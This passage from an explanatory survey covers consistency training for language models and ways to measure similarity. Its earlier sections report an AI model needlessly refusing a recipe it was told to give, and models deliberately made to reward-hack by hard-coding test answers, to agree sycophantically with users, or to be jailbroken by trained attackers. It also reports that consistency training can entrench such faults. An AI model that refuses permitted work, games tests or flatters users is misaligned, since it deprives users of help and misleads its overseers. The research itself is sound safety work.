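In the example of Australia's capital, suppose the model writes "Sydney", which it gives a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives 0.05. The difference in log probability is log 12, about 2.5, so training makes "Sydney" less likely. If the model writes "Canberra", which it gives 0.40 and the teacher gives 0.95, the difference is about −0.9, so training makes "Canberra" more likely. The average difference over the model's own responses is KL(π(·|p̃) ‖ π₀(·|p)), the KL divergence in the opposite direction from BCT's.

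Han and colleagues trained three open models on about 14,000 pairs of prompts to reduce sycophancy. The average share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with the on-policy method. Some of these matches are ordinary mistakes. The biased reasoning rate, which subtracts them, fell by 36% to 72% with BCT and by 76% to 85% with the on-policy method.

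On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods stopped nearly every attack. Han and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, to find that model's weaknesses. Attacks of this kind succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests against the undefended models. Against BCT, they succeeded on 12% for Qwen3 4B and 4% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 0% and 1% against the on-policy method. On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two defences were about equal. The paper gives conflicting averages for BCT: 87% of attacks stopped in the abstract, 87% successful in the introduction, and about 5% successful in the results. Only the last is consistent with the per-model figures.

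Han and colleagues also found that BCT damaged other abilities. After BCT on jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on each of three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, but it kept much of its ability when trained with the on-policy version. After training on sycophancy, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with BCT and at most about 7 with the on-policy method. In contrast, Irpan and colleagues saw MMLU accuracy fall by no more than 1.2 points after BCT on sycophancy. This large difference suggests that BCT's side effects depend heavily on the model and the training settings, and that the gpt-oss-20b results may not be typical.

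The on-policy method can also teach a model to act as if the prompt contained something it lacks. Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and gave the model being trained only the user's request for a recipe. The model learned to mention such hazards unprompted, including in subject areas absent from training. The method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers for two of three models and about as well for the third. In the published example, however, the trained model declines to give the recipe, although the teacher's instructions were to help, add the warning and not refuse.

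The method requires more computation than BCT because the model must write new responses throughout training and the teacher must score them. It also depends on the teacher behaving well on the clean prompt. Han and colleagues compared it only with BCT-style fine-tuning methods, so it is unknown whether it outperforms DPO or ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The case for making consistency a general objective

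*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, a 2026 conference paper by Pres, Li and colleagues, argues that these methods address one instance of a wider problem. Developers usually specify and evaluate a model's behaviour one prompt at a time. A sycophantic answer can look reasonable on its own, and the fault shows only when someone compares it with the answer the model gives to a user who asks the same question but holds a different opinion.

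They propose to train on such comparisons directly. A function φ takes two prompts and the model's two responses. It returns −1 if the prompts stand in a relation that the responses fail to respect, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

ordinary objective + λ × average of φ

which is the penalised loss with its sign reversed. For sycophancy, the relation between the prompts is "same question, different stated opinion", and the responses should have the same meaning. Pres and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which permits only models that satisfy the relation exactly, and a version that finds the closest set of response probabilities that satisfies it and trains the model towards them.

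The same form covers a model's statements about itself. If a model's stated chance of answering a question correctly is 70%, it should be right in about seven of ten attempts. Pres and colleagues note that checking this relation requires knowing the correct answers, unlike in the sycophancy case.

They discuss the objection that the proposal only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to write φ and find the related prompts. They reply that recognising whether two responses agree is easier than writing a correct response, so language models can do much of this. The reply is more convincing for comparing responses than for finding related prompts, because a judge may easily recognise that two answers differ but be wrong that the questions called for the same answer.

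Pres and colleagues keep an objective that rewards helpfulness, because cautious, empty answers could satisfy φ. They don't settle when consistency would make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context. They hope that training on some relations will teach a model to respect others, much as training on some instructions teaches it to follow new ones. Experiments so far only partly support this. Chua and colleagues found that models improved less than half as much on new biases as on the one they were trained against, and Gautam and colleagues found that training against one problem could make another worse.

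Training for logical agreement between different questions is a separate task, although it can use the same objective. A model that accepts "Canberra is the capital of Australia" should reject "Sydney is the capital of Australia", so the penalty has to compare the model's verdict on the second statement with the verdict that follows from the first. Pres and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned models on mutually consistent subsets of their own outputs. Such training can make a model's beliefs coherent without making them true, because rejecting the Canberra statement and accepting the Sydney one is equally consistent.

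## Experiments on deliberately flawed models

Consistency training copies what a model already does, so it could strengthen an existing fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute on models they had first trained to misbehave. Their non-neutrality hypothesis is that consistency training does not in general leave a model's misalignment (behaviour its developers don't want) unchanged. They expected it to suppress brittle faults, which come and go when the prompt or sampling varies, and to amplify stable ones.

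Researchers plant faults in models because natural faults are hard to study. The true rate of misbehaviour in an ordinary model is often unknown, and many other things vary at the same time. A model deliberately trained to show a known fault, called a model organism, lets researchers measure that fault before and after a treatment.

### Four faults and seven methods

| Fault | Training examples that planted it | Test | Average rate before treatment |
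|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | gaming easy tasks, for instance by hard-coding the answers to test cases | 24 tasks that the model can game | 76.1% |
| Sycophancy | about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | the user gives a wrong answer | 77.6% |
| Spurious correlation | restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" goes with a positive rating | reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |
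| Emergent misalignment | subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |

Emergent misalignment is when a model behaves harmfully on many subjects after being trained on one narrow kind of bad example. Africa and Mani planted each of four faults in five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, and in two 70-billion-parameter models, with one seed each. This produced 27 flawed models per fault, or 108 in all.

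The procedure had three phases:

1. Fine-tune a model on examples of the fault and measure how often it misbehaves.
2. Have the flawed model write responses to held-out prompts, which become training labels.
3. Fine-tune the flawed model on these labels and measure again.

Five of the methods differ in how they produce the labels:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log probability per token.
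- Diverse decoding generates three responses with different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a direct answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured one. It keeps the direct answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then an improved version.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own response from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the label.

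Only the other two methods, BCT and ACT, add a penalty to the loss. BCT penalises differences between the model's outputs on a clean prompt and an altered one, and ACT penalises differences between its activations on the two prompts.

### Results of the five labelling methods

The table gives the average change in each fault's rate on the smaller models, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across about 25 runs. A negative number means the fault became rarer.

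| Fault | Self-confidence | Diverse decoding | Multi-view | Self-refinement | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2.8 ± 13.0 | −27.7 ± 28.6 | −2.0 ± 15.6 | −11.6 ± 13.0 | −1.5 ± 12.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.0 ± 2.3 | +0.2 ± 1.6 | −1.4 ± 1.7 | −5.3 ± 5.9 | −1.9 ± 3.3 |
| Spurious correlation | +2.2 ± 7.8 | −3.9 ± 12.1 | +2.5 ± 9.0 | +0.1 ± 11.7 | −2.7 ± 10.5 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 ± 12.0 | −1.7 ± 15.4 | +4.2 ± 14.7 | +7.8 ± 16.8 | +6.0 ± 13.9 |

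Because results vary so much between runs, Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which the fault became rarer. Across all seven methods and all model sizes, that share was 72% for emergent misalignment, 63% for reward hacking, 50% for spurious correlation and 25% for sycophancy.

The figure for reward hacking depends heavily on BCT and ACT. Without them, reward hacking became rarer in 72 of 135 runs, or 53%. Diverse decoding and self-refinement each reduced it in 20 of 27 runs, while the other three labelling methods together reduced it in only 32 of 81. The sycophancy result doesn't depend on BCT and ACT, since the share of runs in which sycophancy became rarer is still 25% without them. However, this measure counts a run with no change as an increase. A model that already agrees with every wrong answer can't become more sycophantic, so the measure may overstate the amplification.

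### Results of BCT and ACT

BCT and ACT had much larger effects, over 20 runs for each method and fault:

| Fault | BCT: average change | BCT: runs with a reduction | ACT: average change | ACT: runs with a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | 19 | −55.2 | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | 19 | −17.2 | 19 |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | 14 | +9.5 | 6 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | 7 | +18.8 | 2 |

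The reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment remain significant for both methods after a correction for 28 comparisons. ACT's increase in sycophancy also remains significant, but BCT's could be due to chance.

Both BCT and ACT seem to have damaged the models. Accuracy on MMLU's four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT. It was about 52% after the labelling methods, although a second table, which groups those runs by model, implies an average of about 33%. A model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to cheat at it, so part of the drop in reward hacking may be a loss of ability. Irpan and colleagues saw no such damage, and Gautam and colleagues report that their models stayed within 0.02% of their original scores on MMLU and a conversation benchmark.

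The way Africa and Mani implemented the penalties may explain the difference. Their main text describes ordinary BCT, but the loss in their appendix matches next-token probabilities at overlapping positions at the ends of the two prompts. In their sycophancy example, the clean prompt ends with "of 56 and 21" and the altered one with "Is this right?" If the program pairs positions by counting back from the end, it compares predictions that follow unrelated words. The targets also come from the model being trained instead of a saved copy, and there is no ordinary loss to discourage the model from giving the same output every time. Nobody has tested whether either of these caused the damage.

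### When selecting a response changes the fault

Africa and Mani also proved a theorem about methods that draw k independent responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned.

- If η never falls as the score rises, the selected response is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and its probability of being misaligned never falls as k grows.
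- If η never rises with the score, both statements reverse.

The proof uses the fact that the highest of k scores tends to exceed a single score. The probability that all k scores are at most t is the probability that one score is at most t, raised to the power k, which is smaller. Selection therefore moves the output towards high scores, and the misalignment rate follows η.

Suppose half of a model's responses score high, half score low, and 30% are misaligned overall. If we sample two responses and select the higher-scoring one, it comes from the high-scoring half with probability 0.75. If 40% of high-scoring and 20% of low-scoring responses are misaligned, the selected response is misaligned with probability 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.35. The table also shows the cases where low-scoring responses are misaligned more often and where both groups are misaligned equally often.

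| Misaligned responses tend to score | Misaligned among high scores | Misaligned among low scores | One response | Best of two | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| higher | 40% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| the same | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| lower | 20% | 40% | 30% | 25% | 21% |

Adding candidates can't push the rate above 40% or below 20%, the rates among high-scoring responses. Of the five labelling methods, only self-confidence fits the theorem exactly, because the others either don't pick a top score or don't draw candidates independently from one distribution. The theorem also covers only the selected response, whereas the experiments measure a model trained on such responses.

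### Evidence that selection was not the main cause

Africa and Mani's estimates of η were nearly flat for most combinations of method and fault. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70B model, for example, η ranged from 47% to 56%, so selection alone could change the rate by less than 9 points. The one clear slope was for reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8B Llama, where the top-scoring responses were misaligned less often. Africa and Mani take this slope as a sign of amplification, but their theorem predicts suppression, and reward hacking fell by 14.9 points on average in that model.

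The effect also persisted without selection among candidates. On the base 8B Llama, labels taken from a single response reduced reward hacking by 17.1 points with self-confidence, 14.6 with diverse decoding and 22.0 with self-rewarding. With 16 candidates, the reductions were smaller, at 9.8, 9.8 and 7.3 points.

The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The paper gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this experiment but about 76% for the same model and fault in a worked example. It also gives 22.78% as the starting rate for a related experiment that reports a fall of 39 points, but a rate of 22.78% cannot fall that far. In that experiment, Africa and Mani replaced half of the labels with another model's. The reduction grew from 19.5 to 39.0 points with labels from an 8B model and shrank from 24.9 to 2.4 points with labels from a stronger 70B model. The two reductions measured before any labels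 were replaced should be equal, so differences of about 5 points may be noise.

A better control is greedy self-training, which generates one response by choosing the likeliest token at each step and uses it as the label, without scoring. Over 20 runs per fault, it reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. Africa and Mani conclude that training on the model's own labels is enough to suppress brittle faults, because the labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally produce. Diverse decoding still reduced reward hacking significantly more than this control did, so its way of producing labels seems to contribute to the reduction.

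For sycophancy, the comparison suggests that scoring or refining the responses contributes to the amplification. The evidence is weak, because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from greedy self-training (p = 0.042), and most of the methods also sampled more randomly than the control. Sycophancy also tended to rise when an external reward model chose the labels from several candidates. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points. This matters for developers who train on the best of N responses, because using a separately trained reward model didn't prevent the increase.

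### Stable and brittle faults

Training a model on its own labels could suppress one fault and reinforce another. For example, suppose a model gives an honest answer with probability 0.4 and each of six different hacks with probability 0.1. It hacks 60% of the time, but its most likely answer is honest, so training on greedy labels, which are its most likely answers, would teach it to be honest. If it instead gave one stock phrase of agreement 60% of the time, the same training would teach it to agree.

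Africa and Mani looked for such a difference by comparing the labels that the instruction-tuned 8B and 70B models gave to identical prompts. The symmetrized KL divergence was roughly ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the hacks varied widely.

This fits the idea that sycophancy is stable and reward hacking brittle, but doesn't test it directly. Two models of different sizes can disagree even if each behaves consistently when its prompt changes. The sycophancy training set had only about 20 examples of one kind of problem, while the reward hacking set had about 1,000, so the uniform responses may reflect the data. If stability were the whole explanation, greedy self-training should also have amplified sycophancy, but the average rate hardly changed.

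At 70B, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. If so, stability depends on the model as well as the fault, and a developer would have to measure it before each use. The ten runs per fault come from only two flawed models with one seed each, so the reversal needs replication.

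### How far the results apply to ordinary models

Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base 8B Llama but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which most chatbots resemble more. Africa and Mani argue that the base-model result still matters because developers increasingly fine-tune base models themselves and may apply consistency training before instruction tuning. They advise treating sycophancy first and then retesting for harmful behaviour.

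They also excluded runs in which they failed to plant the fault, and dropped a fifth fault because fewer than 20% of attempts to plant it succeeded. These exclusions make sense for studying what happens to an existing fault, but they remove the models most like ordinary ones. Choosing models for a high measured rate of the fault also makes a later fall in that rate slightly more likely by chance.

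Emergent misalignment may be a poor stand-in for natural faults. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is more brittle than earlier work implied and depends on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to erase it, but once the data no longer differed in superficial ways, models could acquire and lose it repeatedly. Suppressing emergent misalignment with consistency training is therefore weak evidence that a more deeply learned fault would disappear.

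A model can become sycophantic without anyone deliberately training it to be. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO can pass a teacher model's sycophancy to another model through neutral data in a real training pipeline. A developer could then apply consistency training to a model without knowing that it is sycophantic.

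Starting with a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe result either. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek and Di Gennaro, 2026) describes repeatedly training a model to match its own predictions with a harmless cue added, using each trained model as the next teacher. The model initially refused harmful requests and its training responses were safe, but it became increasingly misaligned over the rounds. This procedure goes beyond a single round of BCT, which keeps one fixed set of clean answers.

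### Why other studies found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, which usually answered the clean prompts correctly, so BCT and ACT trained them to copy mostly good behaviour. Africa and Mani attribute their opposite result to starting with models that were already sycophantic, whose answers to clean prompts often contained the fault.

That explanation doesn't fit the published example. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the altered one adds that the user thinks it is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so a model that can do the calculation would answer 7, and copying that answer should reduce sycophancy. Either the actual clean prompts differed from the example, the models got the plain questions wrong, or the training damaged the models. The evaluation included accuracy on the plain questions,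 which would help to decide between these, but the results tables don't list it.

BCT can remove a planted fault when the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful advice with a system prompt that described the fault. The models almost never misbehaved without that prompt, but with it, those trained on extreme-sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time. One round of BCT on about 200 clean answers brought these rates close to zero. The same amount of ordinary instruction data reduced the fault only partly, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

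The training also worked when the system prompt was paraphrased, with at most 3% of answers misaligned on the sports data. A reader of the post asked whether the models had learned to ignore system instructions in general, and the reply was that they might ignore instructions to give harmful advice. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) raises the same concern in its title, that a model can stop following a cue without learning which cues to follow.

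## How a measure of similarity can be obtained

Before developers can train a model to ignore a cue, someone has to decide that the cue shouldn't matter. They can base that decision on people's judgements, the consequences of acting on the inputs, the way unlabelled data cluster, or a procedure that generates equivalent inputs. Each source requires the developer to know something in advance, and sometimes that is what the model was supposed to learn.

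### Human judgement

Dwork and colleagues want a classifier to treat similar people similarly, so they need a distance between people that suits the task. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Companies can use the same distance and still make different decisions. If it measures differences in creditworthiness, one company may advertise a card to people with good credit and another to people with poor credit, provided each treats people with similar credit alike. Once the distance is known, finding the most useful classifier that meets this requirement is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

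Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is one of the hardest parts of their framework. One of their examples is a cardiology system that looks for similar patients using ultrasound videos, heart sounds and doctors' reports, but it did not yet provide the distance they need.

#### Questions to a judge

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, builds an approximate distance from a limited number of questions. People find it hard to give consistent numerical distances but easier to say which of two cases is closer to a third, so the method relies mostly on the easier question:

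1. Choose a reference case r. Ask the judge "Is r closer to x or to y?" for enough pairs to sort all the other cases by their distance from r.
2. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last cases in the sorted list.
3. If these distances differ by more than a chosen error α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 on each half. Otherwise, give every case in that stretch the distance of its first member.
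4. Estimate the distance between any two cases as the difference between their distances from r.

For 1,000 cases there are 499,500 pairs. Sorting takes roughly 9,000 easy questions, and with α = 0.1 the judge has to give fewer than 200 numerical distances. (That figure comes from counting the splits directly; Ilvento states a lower bound.)

The estimate can exceed the true distance by at most α. For example, if x is 0.5 from r and y is 0.2 from r, x and y must be at least 0.3 apart. Underestimates are safe for fairness, because a classifier that satisfies a stricter limit also satisfies the true one. They are less safe for a reward model. Two answers that are both 0.5 from r get an estimated distance of zero, even if they are 1.0 apart, and a penalty would pull their scores together. To reduce underestimates, Ilvento uses several reference cases and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.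 Apart from rounding, the estimate is at most 2γ too low if some reference case lies within γ of either member of the pair.

The method assumes a fair-minded judge whose answers are consistent and don't change, or several judges who always agree. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the judge say that a comparison is too close to decide. Extending the distance to new cases also requires that a program can learn to tell whether a case lies within a given distance of r. Ilvento supports the method with proofs, but they don't show how consistently real people would answer.

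#### Comparable groups and pairs

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, ask people only which examples are comparable, meaning that they differ in ways irrelevant to the task. Both of their methods start from an existing embedding φ and learn a matrix Σ that weights its directions:

d(x, x′) = (φ(x) − φ(x′))ᵀ Σ (φ(x) − φ(x′))

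The FACE method uses groups of comparable examples. In screening job applications, for instance, all first names should be treated alike, so the differences between their embeddings should be irrelevant. FACE finds the directions in which the group varies most and gives them zero weight. Suppose two embeddings are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). Their squared distance is 0.65, but it drops to 0.01 if FACE gives the first direction zero weight.

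EXPLORE, the other method, uses pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that people call a pair at distance d comparable with probability 2σ(−d), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.09 at distance 3. EXPLORE then chooses the Σ that best fits the labels.

FACE works better with clean groups, but it also erases any relevant feature that varies within a group. Mukherjee and colleagues bound its error by two terms. The first shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the second stays at 1/(ρ − 1), where ρ is the ratio of the weakest irrelevant variation to the strongest remaining variation. The second term is 0.1 at ρ = 11, but at ρ = 2 it is 1, which is as large as the error can be, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. EXPLORE works better with mixed groups because it also learns from pairs that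 are not comparable.

Mukherjee and colleagues used two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, to learn distances between words from 1,200 popular baby names, then ran ten standard tests of association between groups of words. Three of these associations are legitimate, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and both methods kept all three. The other seven reflect stereotypes about race, gender or age. EXPLORE and the version of FACE that removed 50 directions each made five of the seven statistically insignificant. Neither removed the association of maths with male terms and the arts with female ones. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to using only names as comparable examples.

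A second experiment involved predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Mukherjee and colleagues called two people comparable if they were in the same income group but of opposite gender, rather than using human judgements of similarity. Training with the resulting distance made predictions more consistent when a person's recorded race, gender or marital status was changed, but lowered balanced accuracy from 82.9% to about 79%. The distance came from the outcome the classifier had to predict, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works without such labels.

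#### Reports of violations

A person may recognise that two people are treated unequally without being able to state a distance between them. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) therefore uses an auditor who only points out mistakes. In each round, the learner assigns probabilities to a small group of people. The auditor then names one pair whose probabilities differ by more than the pair's distance plus a tolerance, or reports no violation. The auditor never states the distance, which may violate the triangle inequality and may change from round to round.

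Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a violation grows no faster than about √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The same bound applies to the learner's extra classification error compared with the best policy that would have had no violations. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, or 1% of the rounds. The guarantee is weaker for new people from the same distribution. The share of pairs that the average policy treats too differently is at most on the order of 1/T^(1/4), which is 10% after 10,000 rounds.

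For a reward model, the auditor could be a reviewer who looks at a batch of scored answers and points to two that should have scored more alike. The auditor never reports pairs that the model scores too much alike, so the ordinary training labels have to correct those.

*Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) shows that even when the distance is fully known, a classifier can meet the constraint it sets on every pair in the training data and still violate it in the wider population. Rothblum and Yona get a guarantee for the wider population by allowing a small share of pairs to fail and adding some slack to the rest. The number of training examples needed grows with 1/(ε₁²ε₂²), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the permitted increases in the share of failures and in the slack, so halving both takes 16 times as many examples. Because some pairs may fail, the guarantee doesn't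 protect individuals or very small groups.

#### How much difference to tolerate

An audit also needs a tolerance, the largest difference in output that counts as acceptable. Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* that deriving the tolerance from distances in the model's own internal representation, a common practice, can distort comparisons between models. A model that spreads its representations further apart gets a looser tolerance, so its fairness score improves even if its outputs are no more consistent.

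On hospital records, the tolerances derived in this way for four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416, a factor of 1.51. An output difference of 0.40 would violate the strictest tolerance by 0.125 but fall within the loosest. On a second set of records, switching to one fixed tolerance moved a method from last of seven to first. The scores under the fixed tolerance were close together, with 0.300 for first place and 0.307 for second, and each came from only three runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

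Ding and colleagues' audit also differs from the usual idea of individual fairness. It compares the scores of two different tasks on randomly drawn examples and applies the same tolerance to every pair, however similar the examples are. The problem they identify doesn't depend on this design and would arise in any comparison of reward models that uses each model's own embedding distances.

### Consequences

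Another approach ignores appearance and treats two states as similar if they lead to similar results. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, describe the strict version, called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent next states. The smallest difference in reward breaks this relation, so researchers usually work with a graded version, the bisimulation metric. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

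d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(·|s, a), P(·|s′, a)) }

R, P and γ are again the reward, the next-state probabilities and the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible total of probability moved multiplied by the distance d it moves when turning one set of probabilities into the other. d is therefore defined in terms of itself, and a program computes it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

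Take two states with a single action that always leads back to the same state. One pays 1.0 per step and the other 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The formula becomes

d = 0.2 + 0.9 · d

so d = 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. The repeated calculation gives 0.2, 0.38, 0.542 and so on, and comes within 0.02 of the answer after 44 rounds.

The metric limits how far the best achievable values of two states can differ:

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

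In the example, the values are 1.0/0.1 = 10 and 0.8/0.1 = 8, so they differ by 2. Earlier penalties had to assume that the true function was smooth in the chosen distance, but the optimal value function provably has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under the bisimulation metric.

The maximum over actions can make the metric too strict. Suppose two states are identical except that stepping off a ledge gives a reward of -10 in one and -100 in the other. Their distance is at least 90, even though a sensible policy never steps off and the states are equally good. A later version drops the maximum and compares only the rewards and next states that result from a particular policy. The resulting distance bounds the difference between the two states' values under that policy.

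Because the distance depends on the reward, changing the reward changes which states are similar. In simulated lending and college admissions, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues adjust the rewards and observations until the distance between members of different groups is smaller. They then train an ordinary policy, which serves the groups more equally.

#### Similar actions instead of similar rewards

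Two states can earn similar rewards and still call for different actions. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the difference in reward with a difference in the best policy's actions. Their policy similarity metric is

d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W(next states of x, next states of y)

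where π* is the best policy, D measures the difference between its action probabilities, and both sets of next states come from following π*.

The metric comes with a guarantee for transferring a policy between environments. Suppose an agent in a new environment finds the most similar state in a familiar one and copies the best action there. Its total discounted difference from the best policy is then at most

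(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · d*

where d* is the distance between the starting state and its closest match. With γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.19, on a scale that runs to 10. At distance zero the copied policy is optimal. Above a distance of about 0.53 the bound exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the metric on a game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. The game has 286 versions with different obstacle positions and floor heights. They trained agents on 18 versions, arranged in three different ways, and tested them on the other 268. All agents in this comparison also trained on images with randomly altered colours and textures. The table gives the percentage of test versions solved, averaged over 100 runs.

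| Added to training | Widely spread versions | Closely grouped versions | Random versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| reward-based metric | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| policy similarity metric | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Generalisation was worse with the reward-based metric than with no metric. The reward-based metric set the distance between two states to zero if they were equally far from the start, even when one agent was about to reach its obstacle and the other wasn't. The policy similarity metric instead matched states that were equally far from the obstacle.

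The way the network learns the distances matters as much as the distances themselves. The table pairs each metric with a different learning procedure. When Agarwal and colleagues used the policy similarity metric with the procedure from the reward-based row, the network solved only 17.5% of the widely spread versions, compared with 41.4% for the reward-based metric. With the reward-based metric and the procedure from the policy row, it solved 23.1%. The reward-based metric clearly failed under both procedures, while the policy similarity metric succeeded only with its own.

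#### The circularity

Computing either metric requires something that training is supposed to produce. The bisimulation metric uses the reward and next-state probabilities, while the policy similarity metric uses the best policy. In the jumping game, Agarwal and colleagues computed the best policy for the training versions beforehand.

An imperfect policy can be enough to compute a useful metric. They recalculated the metric from policies that took the wrong one of two actions with a set probability. Generalisation stayed near its best up to an error rate of 40% and fell only when the policy was completely random. This is partly to be expected, because a policy that errs 40% of the time still favours the right action in every state. In a harder test, they took policies from an earlier training run on simulated robots with distracting videos in the background. Continuing from these policies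 with the metric gave average scores on unseen backgrounds of 829 for a walking robot and 282 for a running one, compared with 709 and 219 without it.

The circularity is worse for a reward model that scores a complete answer once. No next state follows, so the bisimulation distance between two answers to the same prompt is just the difference between their true rewards. A developer who knew those rewards wouldn't need a reward model. If the developer uses the model's own scores instead, the condition becomes

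|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ |r(x) − r(x′)|

which always holds. Two wordings that the model wrongly scores differently count as different, so the penalty never corrects them. Distances frozen from an earlier version of the model would preserve that version's mistakes in the same way.

### The data's own shape

A developer often has many more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. These inputs are useful under the manifold assumption, which is that real data lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that the correct output changes slowly along that surface. Two points can then be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, where a long chain of small steps joins them.

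To follow the surface, the developer connects each input to its nearest neighbours and gives each connection a weight w that grows with similarity. The graph Laplacian penalty is

R = sum over connected pairs of w_ij · (f(x_i) − f(x_j))²

In matrix form this is fᵀLf, where L is the graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry of L is the total weight of a point's connections, and each other entry is the negative of the weight between two points. *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) credits Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty with proposing this approach for learning from partly labelled data.

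If the labelled values are fixed, the penalty is lowest when every unlabelled value equals the weighted average of its neighbours' values. In a chain of five points with equal weights and labels 0 and 1 at the ends, the three points in between get 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each of these values is also the probability that a random walk along the chain from that point reaches the end labelled 1 before the end labelled 0.

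#### When unlabelled data don't help

Nadler, Srebro and Zhou showed in 2009 that in two or more dimensions this method fails if the number of labels stays fixed while the unlabelled data grow without limit. The solution becomes nearly constant, with a narrow spike at each labelled point. The random walk takes so long to reach a label that its starting point hardly affects which label it reaches.

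Let β be the share of points with labels and ε the distance within which points are connected, on a scale where the data are about 1 across. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) shows that the solution degenerates when β is much smaller than ε² and behaves well when β is much larger.

A rough count explains the threshold. Suppose there are n points with k neighbours each, and a fraction β of the points are labelled. A function that changes gradually across the data differs by about ε between neighbours, so its penalty is on the order of nkε². A function that is constant except for spikes at the labelled points has a penalty of about βnk, because each of the k connections at those βn points contributes about 1. The spiked function therefore has the lower penalty when β is below ε². With ε = 0.1, the developer needs labels on more than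 about one point in 100 for the gradual function to have the lower penalty.

More unlabelled data permit shorter connections, but a large fraction of the points can still need labels. For a graph of n points in d dimensions to stay connected, the connection length ε has to be at least about n^(−1/d), so ε² is at least about n^(−2/d). For a million points in 20 dimensions that is 0.25, which means that, ignoring constants, about a quarter of the points need labels.

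Researchers have proposed several repairs:

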